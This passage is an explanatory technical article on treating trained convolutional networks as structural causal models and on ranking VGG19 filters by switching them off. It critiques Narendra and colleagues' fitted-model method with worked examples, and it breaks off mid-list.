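# Explaining deep networks with structural causal models: building the model and ranking convolutional filters by intervention

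## Convolutional filters, structural causal models, and a network read as one

A convolutional neural network is a program for processing images. Its behaviour depends on numerical weights, which training adjusts using labelled examples. A network trained as a classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each class, such as "cat" or "truck". Computing each score takes millions of multiplications and additions, and listing them explains very little. One line of research therefore borrows the structural causal model from statistics and treats the parts of a trained network as variables that cause one another. Researchers can then find out what a part does by changing it and recording the new prediction. Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, applied this idea to the network's filters, ranking them by how much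 accuracy falls when a filter's output is set to zero.

### Layers, filters and feature maps

The network computes in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. A convolutional layer uses filters, which are small sets of learned weights, such as a three-by-three grid, that slide over the input. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the input number beneath it, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. These sums form a new grid. The layer then applies a simple non-linear function to every entry; a common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the filter's feature map for that image. For example, a filter with negative weights on the left and positive weights of equal size on the right gives large numbers where the image changes from dark to light from left to right, and zeros where the brightness is uniform.

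A filter applies the same weights to every image, but the feature map it produces depends on the image. A layer has many filters, each with its own map. A filter in a deeper layer has a separate slice of weights for each map in the layer before, so its output depends on all of them. In VGG19, one of the image classifiers that Narendra and colleagues studied, the third block of layers outputs 256 maps, and each of the 512 filters at the start of the fourth block takes all of them as input. The last layers turn the final maps into class scores.

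### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables with one equation for each, which fixes the variable's value from its direct causes:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Nᵢ)

PAᵢ are the parents of Xᵢ, the other variables on which it directly depends, and fᵢ can be any function. Nᵢ is a noise term for influences the model leaves out, and the noise terms are independent of one another. The sign := marks an assignment, as in a computer program, and works in only one direction. For example, rain makes the grass wet, so wetting the grass with a hose does not cause rain. Variables whose values come from outside the model are exogenous, and those the equations compute are endogenous. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child turns the equations into a graph. If no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point, the graph is a directed acyclic graph, and the exogenous values are enough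 to compute the endogenous ones, parents before children.

An intervention, written do(X = x) in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the causal graph, X loses its incoming arrows and keeps its outgoing ones. This assumes modularity, which *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes as a change to one mechanism leaving the others unchanged.

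A toy network with two filters shows how prediction, intervention and counterfactual questions differ. Its input is a single number x, the amount of fur in the image. Filter A outputs A := x, filter B outputs B := 2x, and the score for "cat" is Y := A + 2B. Three images with x = 0, 1 and 2 then score 0, 5 and 10, for an average of 5.

A prediction question is about the likely value of Y given an observed value of A. Only the image without fur has A = 0, and it scores 0, so an observer who sees A = 0 should predict Y = 0. An intervention question is about what Y becomes when someone sets A to 0. B still depends on the image, the scores are 0, 4 and 8, and the average falls only from 5 to 4. The observed association overstates A's effect on Y because observing A = 0 also indicates that B = 0.

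A counterfactual question concerns a single case that has already occurred. For example, the image with x = 2 scored 10, and had A been 0, it would have scored 8. Pearl's general method for answering such questions, which *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) sets out for neural networks, has three steps. Abduction infers the exogenous values from what happened, action changes the chosen variable, and prediction recomputes everything downstream. Abduction is useful when there is noise. Suppose the equation were Y := A + 2B + N, with N unknown, and the image with x = 2 had scored 11. Then N must have been 1, and without A the score would have been 9. For a new image with x = 2, there is no observed score from which to infer N, so we can only average over it.

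The average causal effect condenses many interventions into one number. For a variable X with the values 0 and 1 and an outcome Y, it is

ACE = E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)],

where E is the mean over cases. In the noiseless toy network, setting A to 1 instead of 0 lifts the mean score from 4 to 5, so the effect is 1. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, also use an individual causal effect, the output for one input after the intervention minus the output without it. For the removal of A on the image with x = 2, that is −2.

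### The trained network as a causal model without noise

A trained network meets this definition as it stands. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove it in a few lines for feedforward networks, in which information only moves from input to output: each neuron is a function of neurons in the layer before, those functions are the structural equations, and the layering rules out loops. (Recurrent networks do contain loops, and need unrolling into one copy per time step first.) Bleher writes the equations for a whole layer as

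a⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(W⁽ˡ⁾ a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾),

where a⁽ˡ⁾ lists the outputs of layer l, W⁽ˡ⁾ holds its weights, b⁽ˡ⁾ its biases, and σ is the non-linear function. In a convolutional network the variables can just as well be feature maps. The parents of a map in layer m are then all the maps of layer m − 1.

A network read as a structural causal model has no noise terms. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats the input as the only exogenous variable, so a fixed input and a fixed intervention determine every internal value and the output. *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) also includes external randomness such as dropout, a training technique that disables units at random, but classifiers normally run without it after training. Chance then enters only through the choice of images, so an average causal effect depends on both the network and the set of images. A filter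 that matters greatly for photographs of animals may matter little for photographs of vehicles.

Interventions on such a model are exact. In medicine or economics, researchers often cannot set a variable and must work from observational data, for instance with the formula

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = y | X = x, PA = z) P(PA = z),

which averages over the values z of the parents of X. Narendra and colleagues set this formula aside because their graph has too many connections for the computation. Applied to the network's own variables it would fail for a more basic reason. Without noise the parents determine X completely, so the data contain no case in which X takes any other value for the same z. The experimenter has to overwrite the value, and can: the forward pass, the run of the computation from image to prediction, proceeds as usual up to that point and continues from the new value.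 *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) counts this as an advantage over other sciences, since the whole system is open to inspection and to any intervention. The price is computing time. Each component needs a forward pass of its own, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out, so testing 512 filters one at a time on 10,000 images takes about five million passes.

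Counterfactuals are also easy to compute. Abduction has to recover the exogenous values, but the only one here is the image, which the experimenter already has. A forward pass on that image with the filter set to zero therefore gives both the network's prediction under the intervention and the prediction it would have made without the filter.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that most claims worded as counterfactuals about networks are intervention results, because overwriting an activation supplies the action step without a model of the hidden factors that abduction must hold fixed. This concern matters where such factors exist, as in a language model that picks its words partly at random, or in a claim about a concept that corresponds to no variable in the network. It matters much less for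 a deterministic classifier whose weights and input are both known. They also point out that a result for one input does not by itself carry over to others, which is true for classifiers too.

Bleher interprets the counterfactual differently. Setting neurons to zero can put a network into a state that no input would produce, so Bleher changes the input until the chosen neurons output zero and lets the unchanged network compute the rest. In the toy network, A = 0 would then require x = 0, which also makes B zero, and the score would drop from 10 to 0 instead of to 8. This keeps the network in states that it can reach, but it changes the image, whereas the counterfactual used for ranking filters keeps the image fixed and changes the component.

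### Causes in the computation and causes in the world

These effects all occur within a computation, so Karimi distinguishes the causal model of the network from the causal model of the world that produced its data. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) give an example of the difference in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*. A model that predicts drownings from ice-cream sales will raise its forecast when someone enters a higher sales figure, even though selling ice cream does not cause drowning.

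They also prove when the gap closes. A feature's average effect on the prediction is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome in the world, provided that:

- the data leave out no relevant variable;
- the features include no consequence of the outcome;
- the statistical dependencies in the data match the true causal graph;
- the model reproduces the conditional probabilities precisely.

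Unobserved causes can lead to false positives. If an unobserved direct cause has neither a parent nor a child among the features, the causal interpretation fails altogether.

These conditions are demanding, and the theorem concerns input features, not filters. For image classifiers, Cheng and colleagues apply it to the process that assigns labels to pictures, which is still distinct from the photographed scene itself. A filter that responds to grass may have a real effect in the network, raising the score for "cow" on thousands of images, even though grass does not make an animal a cow.

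### What a saliency map answers

Before this work, the usual explanation of an image classifier was a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most for a class score. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020) describes the original version, in which one backward pass computes the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel. The size of the derivative is the pixel's importance, and it measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly.

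Chattopadhyay and colleagues show that, if the inputs do not cause one another, the derivative is the individual causal effect of a tiny change in one input, divided by the size of the change. Narendra and colleagues' claim that saliency maps establish only a correlation is therefore too strong for maps built on derivatives. But the effect of a tiny change can differ greatly from the effect of removing an input. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, object that derivatives describe the network only where a linear function approximates it well, and that they can saturate. For example, if the score is Y := min(A, 1) and A = 5, the derivative is zero, yet removing A takes the score from 1 to 0. Derivatives can also differ between inputs whose removal has the same effect. In an example from Chattopadhyay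 and colleagues, the function x₁x₂ at the point (5, 1000), the derivative is 1000 for x₁ and 5 for x₂, although setting either input to zero makes the output zero.

A plausible-looking saliency map is also weak evidence about a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a 2018 experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues randomised a model's weights and found that its saliency maps could still look plausible.

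The question "What would happen to the prediction without filter n of layer m?" is about removing a part of the network entirely. A map over pixels has no entry for a filter, and derivatives with respect to a feature map again describe the effect of a slight change. The answer to the filter question is a change in a score or in accuracy, which does not show where in the picture the evidence lay.

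### The first three papers

Researchers had modelled neural networks as causal graphs by 2017, and three papers soon afterwards developed the use of such models to explain trained networks. In February 2018 Harradon and colleagues observed that anyone with full access to a network's internals already has a causal model of it. They considered that model correct but nearly useless as an explanation, since a person learns nothing from "this neuron caused the network to detect a pedestrian", so they replaced neurons with learned concepts. In November 2018 Narendra and colleagues kept the filters as variables and fitted simpler equations between one-number summaries of the feature maps.

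Chattopadhyay and colleagues went the other way and eliminated the hidden layers. Substituting each layer's equations into those of the next leaves the output as a single function f of the input features x₁, …, x_k. For a feature with continuous values they define

ACE = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline,

where the baseline is the mean of the first term over values of α spread evenly across the feature's range. Computing that term directly means setting xᵢ to α in every training example, running the network on each and averaging. They approximate it instead:

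E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(∇²f(μ) C).

Here μ is the mean input with its i-th entry set to α, ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives, Tr sums the diagonal entries, and C is the covariance matrix of the inputs with the row and column for xᵢ set to zero. The first-order terms vanish because deviations from the mean average to zero. The method assumes that input features do not cause one another, though they may share a hidden common cause. This assumption is reasonable for neighbouring pixels.

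One of their experiments distinguishes the information in the data from the information the network uses. They trained a small recurrent network on artificial sequences in which only the first three entries carried the class. Their method gave the third entry no credit, while integrated gradients, a method that averages derivatives along a path from a baseline to the input, gave it some. They then replaced each entry in turn with random noise across a million test sequences. The prediction changed 1,956 times for the first entry, 9 times for the second and never for the third. Their method was therefore right that the network did not use the third entry, even though that entry was informative. The other credits matched the test less well, because the published map gives the second entry more credit than the first.

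A later survey by Moraffah and colleagues grouped the three papers as causal "model-based" interpretation, which explains how a model's components affect its decisions, and distinguished them from methods that search for altered inputs. The label suits the work on filters best. According to the survey, the method of Chattopadhyay and colleagues gives the effect of any neuron on the output, but the reduced model in that method keeps only the input and output neurons, so it has no variable for filter n of layer m.

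## Building the causal model: graph, filter summaries and fitted equations

The network's equations represent each filter by its feature map, but a single map can hold more than a thousand numbers, and the equations between maps involve millions of weights. To get a smaller model, Narendra and colleagues take the graph from the network's architecture, choose a function φ that summarizes each feature map as one number, and fit an equation for each filter by regression.

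They tried this on three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. LeNet5 is a small network based on a design from 1998. VGG19 has 19 layers of weights in a plain sequence, and ResNet32 has 32 layers with extra connections that skip some of them.

### Layers or filters as nodes

The network's architecture determines the graph, and Narendra and colleagues let the user choose its level of detail. At the level of layers, the graph is a chain with an arrow from each layer to the next. At the level of filters, every filter in layer i receives an arrow from every filter in layer i − 1. VGG19's standard layout has 5,504 filters in 16 convolutional layers, which gives about 2.2 million arrows. Each arrow represents all the weights that connect one map to one filter, or nine weights for a three-by-three grid.

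The chain of layers is of little use for a ranking because each layer in VGG19 is the only route from the image to the class scores. Setting a whole layer's output to zero therefore makes the network give the same answer for every image. With ten equally common classes, its accuracy is then 10% whichever layer was set to zero, so all the layers tie. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, found the same tie with a different intervention. They trained a 15-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 and deleted one layer at a time, feeding the previous layer's output directly into the next layer. Every deletion reduced accuracy to chance.

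A layer-level variable would also have to summarise hundreds of maps. If φ reduced a layer to one number, all ten class scores would have to come from that number. Narendra and colleagues work only with filters.

Their rule for drawing arrows between filters suits VGG19 but fails for ResNet32. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, who designed the ResNet family, group the layers into blocks and add each block's input to its output:

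y = F(x) + x

Here x is the stack of maps entering the block and F(x) is what the block's layers compute from it. The addition works map by map, so map j of the output is the sum of map j of F(x) and map j of x. The 32-layer network for CIFAR-10 has 15 of these shortcuts, one for each pair of convolutional layers. A filter after a block therefore depends directly on maps from before the block, which the rule does not allow. Those maps are themselves sums, so the dependence goes back further. Unrolling the formula over three blocks, as Veit and colleagues do, gives

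y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₁) + f₃(y₂),

where yᵢ is the output of block i and fᵢ is what its layers compute. A correct graph needs an extra arrow from each map entering a block to the map with the same number leaving it. Narendra and colleagues do not mention the shortcuts. The shortcuts also make "switching off a filter" ambiguous. Setting map j of F(x) to zero leaves map j of x in place, whereas setting the sum to zero also erases everything that earlier blocks contributed to that map.

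If a ResNet's graph has arrows only between neighbouring layers, it wrongly implies that setting one whole layer to zero cuts the scores off from the image, as it would in VGG19. Veit and colleagues removed F from one block at a time in a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, leaving the shortcut in place. For most blocks the accuracy did not noticeably change, and even removing F from the blocks that shrink the maps had only a modest effect.

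### One number per feature map

The summary function φ can be any function from a grid of numbers to a single number, and the choice determines which questions the model can answer. Narendra and colleagues tried two, both built on the Frobenius norm of a feature map M, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

‖M‖ = √(Σₚ Σ_q m²ₚ_q)

A filter that responds strongly to an image has a map with a large norm. The binary version of φ compares the norm with a threshold:

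φ(M) = 1 if ‖M‖ < μ + σ, and 0 otherwise.

μ is the filter's average norm over the dataset, and σ measures how much the norm varies. (Narendra and colleagues call σ the variance, though only a standard deviation is in the same units as the norm.) They wanted the bit to indicate whether a filter has high or low variance, because earlier research had found that filters with low variance contain more information. But a filter's variance over a dataset is one fixed number, and a variable in the causal model has to change from image to image. What the formula actually records is whether the filter's response to this image is far above its average.

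The other version of φ is the norm itself. It preserves more information than a bit does, and it has a useful property at zero: a norm is zero only if every entry in the map is zero. Setting the variable to 0 therefore corresponds to exactly one change in the network, switching the filter off. Any positive norm is shared by many different maps, as in this example:

```
diagonal map      corner map      weights of a next-layer filter
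    3  0             0  5                    1  0
    0  4             0  0                    0  1
```

Both maps have norm 5, since 3² + 4² = 5². The next-layer filter adds the top-left and bottom-right entries, so it returns 7 for the diagonal map and 0 for the corner map. An equation whose only input is the norm must predict the same value for both. If the two maps are equally common, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 3.5, which is off by 3.5 for each map.

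Real networks depend on this lost spatial pattern. Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, trained VGG-16, a slightly smaller relative of VGG19, to 74.10% accuracy on a 100-class version of the dataset. They then randomly rearranged the entries within each map entering the last 30% of the convolutional layers. Rearranging a map does not change its norm, yet accuracy fell to 23.49%. When they instead shuffled the order of the maps and kept each one intact, accuracy fell to 1.04%, about the level of guessing. Which filter responded therefore matters even more than where it responded, which is an argument for at least keeping a separate number for each filter.

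Fan and colleagues also trained a network with the rearrangement already in place, and it reached 74.07% accuracy. The late layers can therefore learn to work without spatial patterns, although a normally trained network uses them. So a model built on norms alone could classify images well but compute its answers differently from a normally trained network.

### Fitting an equation for each filter

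A causal model of discrete variables can store its equations as tables, which list the probability of each value of a variable for every combination of its parents' values. Narendra and colleagues show why tables are impossible here. In VGG19, each filter at the start of the fourth block has 256 parents. Even if every parent is a single bit, its table needs 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁷⁷ rows, and the images of CIFAR-10 could provide examples for at most 60,000 of them. Narendra and colleagues instead fit a function

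rⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ = fⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾(r₁⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾, …, r_k⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾),

where rⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the summary of map j in layer i, and k is the number of filters in the layer before. This is an ordinary regression problem. They run the images through the network, record the summary of every map, and look for the function that best predicts each summary from those one layer earlier. If f is linear, a filter at the start of the fourth block gets 256 coefficients and a constant. The network itself uses 2,304 weights and a bias for the same filter. The fitted equation has no noise term, although the summaries do not fully determine one another.

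Recorded activations are observational data. Many filters may never produce an all-zero map on a real photograph, so an equation fitted only to such data would have to extrapolate to predict the effect of switching a filter off. Narendra and colleagues therefore add runs with interventions, in which they set a random 10% of a layer's filters to zero (about 26 in a layer with 256 maps), let the network compute the later layers, and record the summaries there.

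For the binary summaries of VGG19, they compared three kinds of classifier:

| Classifier | Average accuracy over filters | Accuracy for the worst filter |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.926 | 0.526 |
| Support vector machine | 0.848 | 0.659 |
| Random forest | 0.987 | 0.722 |

Narendra and colleagues give no baseline for these figures. If a filter's norms follow a bell curve and σ is the standard deviation, about 84% of images fall below the threshold. A classifier that always answered 1 would then score about 0.84, so the support vector machine may have learned almost nothing.

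For the norms they used linear regressions and reported the mean squared error:

| Network | Average error over filters | Error for the worst filter |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.361 | 12.9 |
| ResNet32 | 3.44 | 307.3 |
| LeNet5 | 22.2 | 375.9 |

Ridge regression and LASSO, variants that penalise large coefficients, had similar errors. Another variant, least-angle regression, failed on VGG19, with an average error of 73.1. It is hard to say how good the successful fits are, because the errors depend on the scale of the norms and Narendra and colleagues do not report the share of the variation that the equations explain. LeNet5's average of 22.2, for example, corresponds to a typical miss of about 4.7, which would be large for norms around 5 and negligible for norms around 500. The gap between the average and the worst filter is a problem on any scale, though, because ranking the filters requires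 a usable equation for each one.

Even an equation that predicts well can have misleading coefficients. If the norms of two parents almost always rise and fall together, many ways of dividing the weight between them predict equally well but imply different effects of switching off just one parent.

### The lost pattern as a hidden common cause

The information that φ discards can also bias the coefficients, however much data there is. Suppose filter A outputs the diagonal map from the example above on half the images and the corner map on the rest. Filter B, in the same layer, has norm 1 on the images with the diagonal map and norm 0 on the others. Filter C, in the next layer, applies the weights shown above to A's map and has zero weight on B's map. C therefore outputs 7 on half the images and 0 on the other half, and B has no effect on C.

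A regression on the norms gets this wrong. A's norm is 5 on every image, so it cannot explain why C varies. B's norm predicts C perfectly, so the fitted equation is C = 7 × r_B, where r_B is B's norm. According to this equation, switching B off on an image with the diagonal map reduces C from 7 to 0, but in the network C stays at 7. The content of the image determines both B's norm and A's spatial pattern, and the pattern determines C. B's norm and C are therefore confounded, and because the fitted model has no variable for the pattern, the regression treats their association as an effect of B.

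Adding runs with interventions helps only a little. Suppose B is off in a random tenth of the runs and A is left alone. Out of 100 runs:

- 45 have r_B = 1 and C = 7;
- 5 have r_B = 0 and C = 7, because of the intervention;
- 50 have r_B = 0 and C = 0.

The average of C is 7 when r_B = 1 and 35/55 ≈ 0.64 when r_B = 0, so the coefficient falls from 7 to about 6.4, although the true effect is still 0. Comparing each intervention with the normal run on the same image would give the right answer, but a regression that pools all the runs does not make that comparison.

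Researchers have studied this problem for aggregated variables in general. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) describes an analysis that treats setting a total as if it were observing it. Confounding can then make the total appear to affect an outcome that neither it nor its components influence. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) warns that comparing two levels of an aggregate can mean comparing unlike components. For example, norms of 5 and 6 may belong to maps with completely different patterns.

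A regression on an aggregate can still have a causal meaning, as Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, show with a shop that sells two products at prices α₁ and α₂. The owner wants to know how revenue depends on the total number of items sold. If the sales of the two products are independent, with variances σ₁² and σ₂², regressing revenue on total sales gives the slope

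(α₁σ₁² + α₂σ₂²) / (σ₁² + σ₂²).

With prices of 1 and 3 and equal variances, the slope is 2. This is the correct effect of changing the total if the mix of products at each total stays as it usually is. Zhu and colleagues call such a change a natural macro-intervention. But an owner who raises the total by advertising only the more expensive product earns 3 for each extra item.

The regression on filter norms makes the same kind of assumption. Its estimate of C at r_B = 0 reflects the map A usually has when r_B = 0, which is the corner map. But switching B off in the network doesn't change A's map. So although setting B's norm to zero is an unambiguous intervention, the fitted equation describes a different one, in which A also has the corner map.

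Discarding information also makes the graph wrong. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) discusses the abstract invariance condition, which allows two detailed states to share a summary only if they have the same downstream effects. The two maps with norm 5 violate this condition because they share a summary but have different downstream effects.

Xia and Bareinboim explain the consequences with an example about insurance. Two companies offer three plans. Claims succeed 90% of the time under plans 1 and 3, but only 10% of the time under plan 2. An analyst merges plans 1 and 2 into the category "cheap". Among customers with a cheap plan, four in five have plan 1 at one company and only one in five at its competitor. Giving a customer a cheap plan, with the usual mix at each company, then leads to success rates of

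0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

The company affects the claim only through the plan, but it still affects it when the price category is fixed. The graph of the simplified variables therefore needs a direct arrow from company to claim.

By the same reasoning, a graph of filter norms needs arrows from filters two layers back. Xia and Bareinboim's rule also applies to these new arrows, so a filter may end up with parents in every earlier layer. Filters that share a parent need a further connection to represent a hidden common cause. Narendra and colleagues' graph is therefore correct for VGG19's full feature maps but generally incorrect for their norms. The definition of a structural causal model also requires the parts of the norms that the equations leave unexplained to be independent, and they are not.

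Xia and Bareinboim keep the lost information as a random term whose distribution depends on the earlier variables. Intervening on a summary then means choosing at random among the detailed interventions that match it. Questions about the simplified model therefore have well-defined answers, which average over the different maps that share a norm.

### The accuracy check on CIFAR-10

To check the fitted model as a whole, Narendra and colleagues replaced the network's layers with the model's equations and counted how often it gave the correct label. They considered the results for the norm version "reasonable and satisfactory". The last two columns below follow from the accuracies, assuming both refer to the same images.

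| Network | Accuracy of fitted model | Accuracy of network | Minimum disagreement | Maximum disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.902 | 0.910 | 0.8% | 18.8% |
| LeNet5 | 0.830 | 0.706 | 12.4% | 46.4% |
| ResNet32 | 0.727 | 0.924 | 19.7% | 34.9% |

Accuracy measures agreement with the labels, whereas a model of a network should agree with the network, including its mistakes. A perfect model of LeNet5 would match its accuracy of 0.706. The fitted model's accuracy is 12.4 percentage points higher, so it must give a different answer from the network on at least 12.4% of the images. ResNet32's fitted model must differ from its network on at least 19.7% of images. The missing shortcuts may contribute to ResNet32's mismatch, but Narendra and colleagues did not test a graph that includes them.

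VGG19's two accuracies are close, but the predictions behind them could still differ often. When two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, so they can disagree on at most the sum of their error rates, here 9.8% + 9.0% = 18.8%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) proves this bound, and *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) derives it from the triangle inequality. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also measured disagreement between networks of equal accuracy by training a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 several times, changing only the random elements of training. The networks averaged 91.66% accuracy but disagreed on 7.96% of images. Even with the same starting weights and the same order of training images, networks trained on graphics processors disagreed on 3.7%.

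If separate copies of one design differ this much, similar accuracy is weak evidence that a much simpler model reproduces VGG19's behaviour. Counting the images on which the fitted model and the network give the same answer, both normally and with filters switched off, would test this directly, but Narendra and colleagues do not report that count.

The binary version did worse than random guessing, even though its best classifiers predicted the average filter's bit correctly 98.7% of the time. Small errors add up across a layer. With 512 filters, about seven bits are wrong on a typical image, and if the errors were independent, the chance of predicting the whole layer correctly would be 0.987⁵¹² ≈ 0.001. The next layer's equations then receive a combination of bits that the network did not produce. Errors in the same layer are probably related, so the true chance may be higher, but high average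 accuracy per filter is still weak evidence that the whole model is accurate.

Narendra and colleagues attribute the failure to lost information. That would explain a score near 10%, since a model with no information is right about one time in ten. A score below chance suggests an additional fault, possibly in the threshold formula, which turns an unusually high class score into 0 and the other scores into 1. A program that picks the class with the largest output would then avoid the class that the network favours. This is a guess, because Narendra and colleagues do not explain how they converted the bits into a label.

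The norm version raises a different puzzle. Its equations are linear, and a chain of linear equations is equivalent to a single one. If r⁽²⁾ = W₂r⁽¹⁾ + b₂ and r⁽³⁾ = W₃r⁽²⁾ + b₃, then

r⁽³⁾ = (W₃W₂)r⁽¹⁾ + (W₃b₂ + b₃).

Here r⁽ˡ⁾ lists the norms in layer l, W holds the coefficients and b the constants. If each layer's equations receive the output of the previous ones, the fitted VGG19 is a single linear function of the norms in the first layer, which has 64 filters in the standard design. Such a function seems unlikely to label 90.2% of the images correctly. When Fan and colleagues removed the spatial information from the last 77% of VGG-16's layers and retrained the network, its accuracy on the 100-class dataset was only 57.05%, even though it still had all its non-linear steps.

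More plausibly, the equations received the network's real norms at some later layer, or the calculation included a non-linear step that Narendra and colleagues do not mention. They compare the procedure to a forward pass but give no further details. If the final equations did receive real norms from the layer before, the check tested only those equations, but the estimated effect of switching off an early filter depends on all the equations between that filter and the output.

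It is also unclear whether Narendra and colleagues tested the equations on held-out images, which played no part in the fitting. They refer to a single dataset D when they calculate μ and σ, fit the regressions and measure accuracy, and they report no split into training and test images. The networks' own accuracies look like test results, since ResNet32's 0.924 is almost identical to the 0.925 that He and colleagues obtained on the CIFAR-10 test set. If the equations were fitted and tested on the same images, the random forests' 0.987 could partly reflect memorisation. If the fitted models were scored on training images and the networks on test images, that might explain why the fitted LeNet5 outperforms the original, because networks usually do better on images they have trained on. The limits on disagreement in the table would then not apply.

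## Ranking filters by switching them off in the fitted model

Narendra and colleagues use the norm version of the fitted model to rank the filters within each layer of VGG19. A filter ranks higher the more accuracy the model loses when that filter's norm is zero. To score filter n of layer m, they take the norms for one image and work forwards:

1. Set the norm of filter n to zero and keep the other norms in layer m.
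2. Use the fitted equations to compute the norms in layer m + 1, then in each later layer, up to the ten class scores.
3. Check whether the class with the highest score is the correct one.
4. Repeat this for every image in the dataset D and average the results.

They write the average as

E[Y | do(X = x)] = (1/|D|) Σᵢ Yᵢ,

where X is the filter's norm, x is zero here, and Yᵢ is the outcome for image i after the intervention. In their general definition, Y is a unit in the network's last layer, such as the score for "cat". The ranking uses accuracy, so Yᵢ has to be 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The filter's importance is the model's normal accuracy minus this average.

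### An example with four images

Suppose a model has two filters with norms a and b, its score is s = 2a + b, and its answer is right when s exceeds 2. It classifies four images:

| Image | a | b | s | s with a off | s with b off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Right answers | | | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Switching off filter a reduces the number of right answers by two, and switching off filter b reduces it by one, so a ranks first, with an importance of 50 percentage points compared with 25 for b.

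Accuracy does not reflect score changes that leave the answer right. On image 3, switching off filter a lowers the score from 7 to 3, but the answer stays right, so this adds nothing to a's importance. The mean score would include this drop. It is 4.25 normally, 1.5 without a and 2.75 without b. Both measures rank a first here, but their rankings can differ when switching off a filter changes many scores and few answers.

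### The published ranking

For each of VGG19's first nine convolutional layers, Narendra and colleagues list the three least important and the three most important filters. Two of the nine rows are:

| Layer | Least important filters | Most important filters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 55, 10 | 15, 11, 20 |
| 9 | 101, 317, 441 | 309, 162, 373 |

The full list names 54 of the 1,920 filters these layers have in the standard design. There is no ranking for the other seven layers, for LeNet5 or for ResNet32. The filter numbers are only positions in one trained network, so retraining VGG19 from different random weights would probably make filter 15 of the first layer respond to something else.

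Narendra and colleagues do not report the accuracy drops behind the ranking. Switching off filter 15 might lower accuracy by 10 percentage points or by 0.01, and the gap between the most and least important filters in a layer might be tiny.

They also give no measure of uncertainty, which matters when the drops are small. Suppose switching off a filter turns 30 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, out of 10,000 images. Accuracy drops by 0.10 percentage points, with a standard error of about √50/10,000, or 0.07 points. The 95% interval is about −0.04 to 0.24 points, so the filter might not matter at all on new images. In a layer with 512 filters, many neighbours in the ranking could differ by this little.

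Rankings can be stable, though. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) found a 95.67% correlation between the effects of single removals on training images and on test images. Narendra and colleagues could have run the same check on their model.

In a detailed, more recent ablation report, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) removed blocks of layers from several image classifiers by replacing each block's output with its average. They tested whether each drop in accuracy could be due to chance by comparing results on the same 50,000 images with and without the block, and corrected for the number of blocks tested.

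They also ran a control that disturbs the network at the same place and by the same amount as the removal, but shuffles the disturbance across channels so that it no longer matches what the block computed. They report the difference between the two accuracy drops with an interval obtained by resampling the images 2,000 times. In the smallest MambaVision model, removing the top-ranked block lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, and the control lowered it by 1.29. That block therefore ranked first because the network is fragile at that position, whatever information the block carries. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, removal lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the control, so the test does detect blocks whose content matters. The accuracy drop from removing a filter could also reflect fragility at that position rather than what the filter computes, even if the drop is measured perfectly.

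The most serious omission is a comparison with the real network. The fitted VGG19 disagrees with the real one on at least 0.8% of images, which may be more than the effect of most single filters. Even an accurate fitted model can rank filters wrongly. In the four-image example, an equation that always returned s = 3 would get every image right but give both filters an importance of zero. Switching off the 54 listed filters one at a time in VGG19 itself would show whether the filters ranked highest matter more than those ranked lowest. With 10,000 images, this would take 540,000 forward passes.

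### Switching filters off in the network itself

Narendra and colleagues justify the fitted model by the computation it saves. They describe the standard ablation test as removing a component, retraining the network on the same data and measuring the new accuracy. Retraining a large network once for every filter takes a lot of computation, whereas they build the causal model only once.

But zeroing a filter doesn't require retraining, only another forward pass per image with the weights unchanged. Three different quantities are involved:

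- The frozen effect is the loss of accuracy when the filter is off and all other weights stay the same.
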